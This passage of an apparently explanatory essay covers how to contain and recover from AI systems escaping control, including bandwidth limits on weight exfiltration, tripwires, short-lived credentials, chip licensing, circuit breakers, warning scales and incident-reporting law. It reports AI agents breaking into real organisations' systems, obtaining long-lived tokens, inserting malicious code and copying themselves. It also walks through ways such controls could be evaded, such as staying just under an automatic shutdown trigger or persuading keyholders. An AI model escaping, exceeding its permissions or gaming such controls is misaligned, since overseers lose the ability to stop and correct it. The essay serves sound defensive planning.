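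| Chips that report their location | Hidden hardware | New chip features, less privacy | US bill pending |
| Chips that need renewed licences | Hardware nobody can reach | One failure could stop many chips | Proposal |
| Circuit breakers | Slow human reactions | False alarms | Standard in markets and reactors, new for AI |
| Reserves of food, medicine and power | Shutdowns too harmful to order | Public money | Uneven |

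### Inside the developer

OpenAI could end the July incident by stopping its own runs, because the weights had apparently never left its hardware. One way to keep weights from leaving is to limit the server's outgoing bandwidth, since the files are large. A server that sends 300 users at once 100 tokens (fragments of words) a second each, at about four bytes per token, needs only about one megabit a second. At that limit, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to leave, even if the AI used the whole connection. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would still get out in about 30 hours.

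RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a stricter design, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Companies could build such a centre today with proven technology, but RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because the restrictions rule out most ordinary uses. The restrictions would also rule out much research, and the model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype.

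OpenAI took less drastic measures after July. According to OpenAI, high-risk model code must now run inside virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster. The company is also adding deceptive tripwires. A typical example is a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt raises an alarm.

A complete inventory of saved model weights helps with the clean-up. OpenAI's search for copies of its own model missed a checkpoint for six days, and such an inventory would have included it. Keeping an inventory accurate is difficult. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in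 April. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection on, although Claude's instructions stated that there wasn't one. An inventory can't list copies that an AI makes in secret, but it gives investigators a reason to suspect anything running that isn't on it.

If permissions expire quickly, a credential that responders miss will soon stop working. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long access tokens from OpenAI's package server. If responders had overlooked one, it could have kept working long after the tests ended. With tokens that last an hour, an agent has to keep requesting new ones, and responders can shut down the service that issues them. Cloud companies already offer short-lived credentials.

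People can't approve every permission renewal, however. If 500 agents each need a new permission every hour, that makes 12,000 approvals a day, which would take 33 hours at ten seconds each. Software has to handle most of them, and the agents must not be able to access that software.

Shutdown tools can also stop working without anyone noticing. Barrett and colleagues point out that a control system can become inadequate well before it fails, and that weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several at once. They recommend regular audits and a check whenever somebody changes the system. Suppose a shutdown tool has a 2% chance each month of breaking unnoticed. If staff test and repair it once a year, it will be broken about 11% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 1%.

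OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by workload, type of agent or task. It is also defining which behaviour requires staff to escalate an alert, and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. These rules address the failure of 27 June, when staff let the run continue. Much of this work was still under development in August. The most convincing way to check these measures would be to stop a large run without warning the people who depend on it, but few companies will want to pay for that often.

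### Clouds, chips and circuit breakers

Cloud companies can also help by verifying their customers' identities, which lets them refuse an AI that uses a false identity or find its account later. Somani and colleagues want governments to share more information about compute and track who has it. Rules that apply only to very large training runs would miss an escaped copy running on sixteen chips. A threshold low enough to catch that copy would also cover a great many small companies, and a human helper with a real passport could still pass the identity check.

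Chips that report their location would help officials find the hardware an escaped AI is running on. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China, would require companies to verify the location of advanced AI chips through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips. Signals are the hardest of these to fake. A trusted server could send a random number to a chip, which would sign it with a secret built-in key and send it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time. Relaying the message can only lengthen the delay, so somebody faking the location would have to extract the key and reply from a machine closer to the server.

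The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing. In November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill.

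Even a perfectly accurate location report wouldn't show what a chip is running. If an AI rented chips in an ordinary data centre, their reported location would look normal.

Chips that need a renewed licence to keep running would give officials more control, because they could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. With 30-day licences, a chip would run for an average of 15 days after officials decided to stop it. Daily licences would cut that to 12 hours, but a day-long failure of the licensing service could then stop AI chips around the world. Older chips would lack the feature, but if the number of chips in use doubled every year and all new ones had it, at most an eighth would be without it after three years. Small models on household devices would be unaffected.

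Circuit breakers act automatically, without human approval. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a loss of power drops the rods and stops the chain reaction. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for AI accidents that would likewise disconnect the system if the breaker itself failed. A company could limit how many decisions its agents make per minute, and governments could prepare to separate parts of a national network. He thinks this would be politically easy to adopt because people already accept such devices elsewhere.

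People who know what triggers an automatic shutdown can plan around it, unlike a reactor with control rods. When China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker in January 2016, investors seem to have rushed to sell before it halted trading, and regulators dropped it within the week. Similarly, if an automatic shutdown were triggered at 100 new servers an hour, an AI that knew this could avoid it by starting 99.

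### Plans, warnings and reporting duties

In 2025, Somani and colleagues reviewed emergency preparedness and found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They advise developers to write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should agree on criteria for detecting an incident, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. These measures are cheap compared with a shutdown, and they would reduce the time people spend arguing about who should decide.

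The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a common scale of warnings in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The scale is based on a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It covers seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from good behaviour. At Level 0 there is no such behaviour, and at Level 1 it appears only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, Level 3 consistent patterns across several deployments, and Level 4 widespread incidents with measurable harm. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

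The scale takes a lot of judgement to apply. In August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2, although the scale's description of Level 4 includes three or more of the behaviours in a single case, and the institute found three when Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project. Level 2 is still defensible, since such incidents weren't widespread and that one did no known harm. A bigger limitation is that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave the responses to later publications. A warning level will speed up a response only if officials know what they must do when it rises.

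The institute also ran two tabletop exercises, in April and June 2025, about a fast-moving loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that policymakers didn't understand what such an event could involve, and that monitoring and response lagged well behind AI's capabilities. The first conclusion is better supported, because a tabletop exercise can show what people know but can't test their tools. Companies hold exercises too, though not always about shutdown. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that they are preparing for the public's reaction to a disaster.

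In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend that deployers start with a simpler step, which is to control where they use an AI, what tools it has and what it may do with them. They recommend this because nobody can yet say which abilities make an AI dangerous. An agent should get only the permissions its task requires. They expect companies to loosen these limits, because an agent with broader permissions can earn more.

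The result would be what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misaligned goals or a plain malfunction. For example, when users asked some early OpenAI models about one very rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Since nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, Stix and colleagues argue that even solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. Society would have to keep loss of control in "perennial suspension" by continually testing and monitoring AI systems and having emergency plans that are easy to carry out. People would have to reassess the danger whenever an AI's abilities, permissions or uses changed.

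The claim that most paths eventually lead to loss of control is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't include an estimate of how soon. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 39% over fifty years, while a 0.01% chance adds up to half a percent. Malfunctions also seem more likely to cause accidents that people can stop by switching the system off than to cause escapes. But the advice to plan for failure holds at either rate.

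Some of this planning is now required by law. The Californian, New York and Illinois laws mentioned earlier all cover safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under California's SB 53, large developers must update their safety framework every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI every three months, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law firm ZwillGen says they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases.

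According to a California State Assembly analysis, the state's AI safety law, SB 53, counts the theft or leak of model weights, or loss of control of a model, as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escaped copy that paid for its own computing would therefore not count under either heading until someone was hurt. The law didn't cover OpenAI's July incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

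The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, is better suited to recovery. Developers who sign it must assess and reduce the risk of loss of control, and must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code explicitly counts a model copying its own weights as such a breach. In the earlier example, a copy on rented chips could afford a second copy after eight days, so a report on the fifth day might come in time, but one on the fifteenth would not. Signing is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

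Governments can also make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although no state has acted on their work. Medicines and backup power would come next. In the earlier calculation, officials needed to think a threat at least 10% likely before ordering a shutdown. If reserves halved the harm, they could order one at 5%. The same reserves would help in a war or a severe solar storm, so governments wouldn't have to justify the cost by the risk from AI alone.

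### Security from physical limits

All these measures might fail against an AI far more capable than the people who designed them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* proposes building security on limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. These limits come from the theory of computation, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world.

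In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. But most encryption relies on a hard mathematical problem that a smarter attacker might solve. As a last resort, Alice and Bob therefore use a one-time pad, which doesn't rely on such a problem.

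Alice and Bob first share a secret string of random ones and zeros as long as the message. Alice flips each digit of the message where the string has a one and leaves the rest alone. Bob flips the same digits back to read it. For every possible message of that length, exactly one string would have produced what AIvan intercepts, and all the strings were equally likely. So AIvan learns only the message's length, if the string is truly random, stays secret and is never reused.

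Gruetzemacher builds on this idea, and thinks such limits can make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. He gives two examples. Robots would stop working unless they periodically received a cryptographic authorisation from equipment under human control, and their hardware would check for it in a way no software could override. Large power plants would have a physical off switch that nobody could disable over a network, and restarting a plant would require two people to identify themselves in person. Even an AI that had taken over every connected computer would still depend on electricity that people could cut off, and it couldn't keep an army of robots running to stop them.

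This is a plausible way to close particular routes to permanent control, but people can still give secrets away. A one-time pad can't stop Bob from telling AIvan the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is unreliable and risks exposure, and that designers can require several people to act together, for example by splitting a secret among them. Designers can make the secret the height where a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, then give each of three people a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the secret, but a single point fits every possible secret.

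Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one keyholder. If there are three keyholders and it must persuade all of them, its chance is 0.8%. But if each keyholder is available only 90% of the time, all three will be available together only 73% of the time, so a company may appoint spares. With ten keyholders, any three of whom are enough, the AI's chance rises to about 32%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but one convincing forged emergency might fool them all.

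An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm reached computers at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably on USB drives people carried in. The essay also argues that strengthening the world's infrastructure could take years, which is too slow if AI improves quickly. If power plants last 40 years and only new ones get the physical switch, three-quarters will still lack it after a decade. Retrofitting would be faster but cost more.

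The same essay acknowledges that the approach has one large advantage, which is that it would work no matter who built the AI and so could protect people even from open models.

Gruetzemacher admits that experts would have to compile an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, and that it's unclear which organisation could do this. If an AI had 50 possible routes to permanent control and engineers had a 98% chance of closing each one, they would have a 36% chance of closing them all. His claim is therefore convincing for scenarios that depend on a particular machine, such as a power plant without a manual switch, but nobody has shown that it covers enough other scenarios. Closing most of the routes would still help, because the AI would have to find an open one and might expose itself while looking.

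### Could preparation backfire?

A tool that can stop many machines is also a weapon for anyone who gains control of it. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. If an escaped AI gained control of a licensing system for chips, it could shut down the computers that defenders were using against it.

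Designers can reduce this danger by making it easier to stop a system than to restart it. One authorised person might be enough to halt a test, while a restart would require several. That suits a research cluster, where a mistaken stop only wastes work. A wrongful stop at a power grid could kill people, so a stop there should also require several people, preferably at the site.

Governments might abuse these powers as well. A state that licensed chips could threaten to switch off another country's data centres during a trade dispute. Buyers who feared this would look for chips without the feature, leaving more hardware that could not be shut down this way. Shared control between countries might reassure buyers, but it would slow an emergency order.

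Preparation might also encourage developers to take more risks. Suppose one escape in ten would become unrecoverable, and good preparation reduces that to one in twenty. If developers then become careless enough to let twice as many systems escape, the number of unrecoverable escapes stays the same. OpenAI gave a hint of this in July, when it switched off safeguards inside a sandbox that it expected to hold.

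The pressure to take risks mostly comes from competition, however, and Stix and colleagues expect companies to widen AI's permissions for commercial reasons anyway. Refusing to prepare might make companies more careful, but it would also make an escape harder to recover from. A regulator could instead require companies to delay a model's release after a failed shutdown drill, so that they couldn't use a plan that didn't work to justify going ahead.
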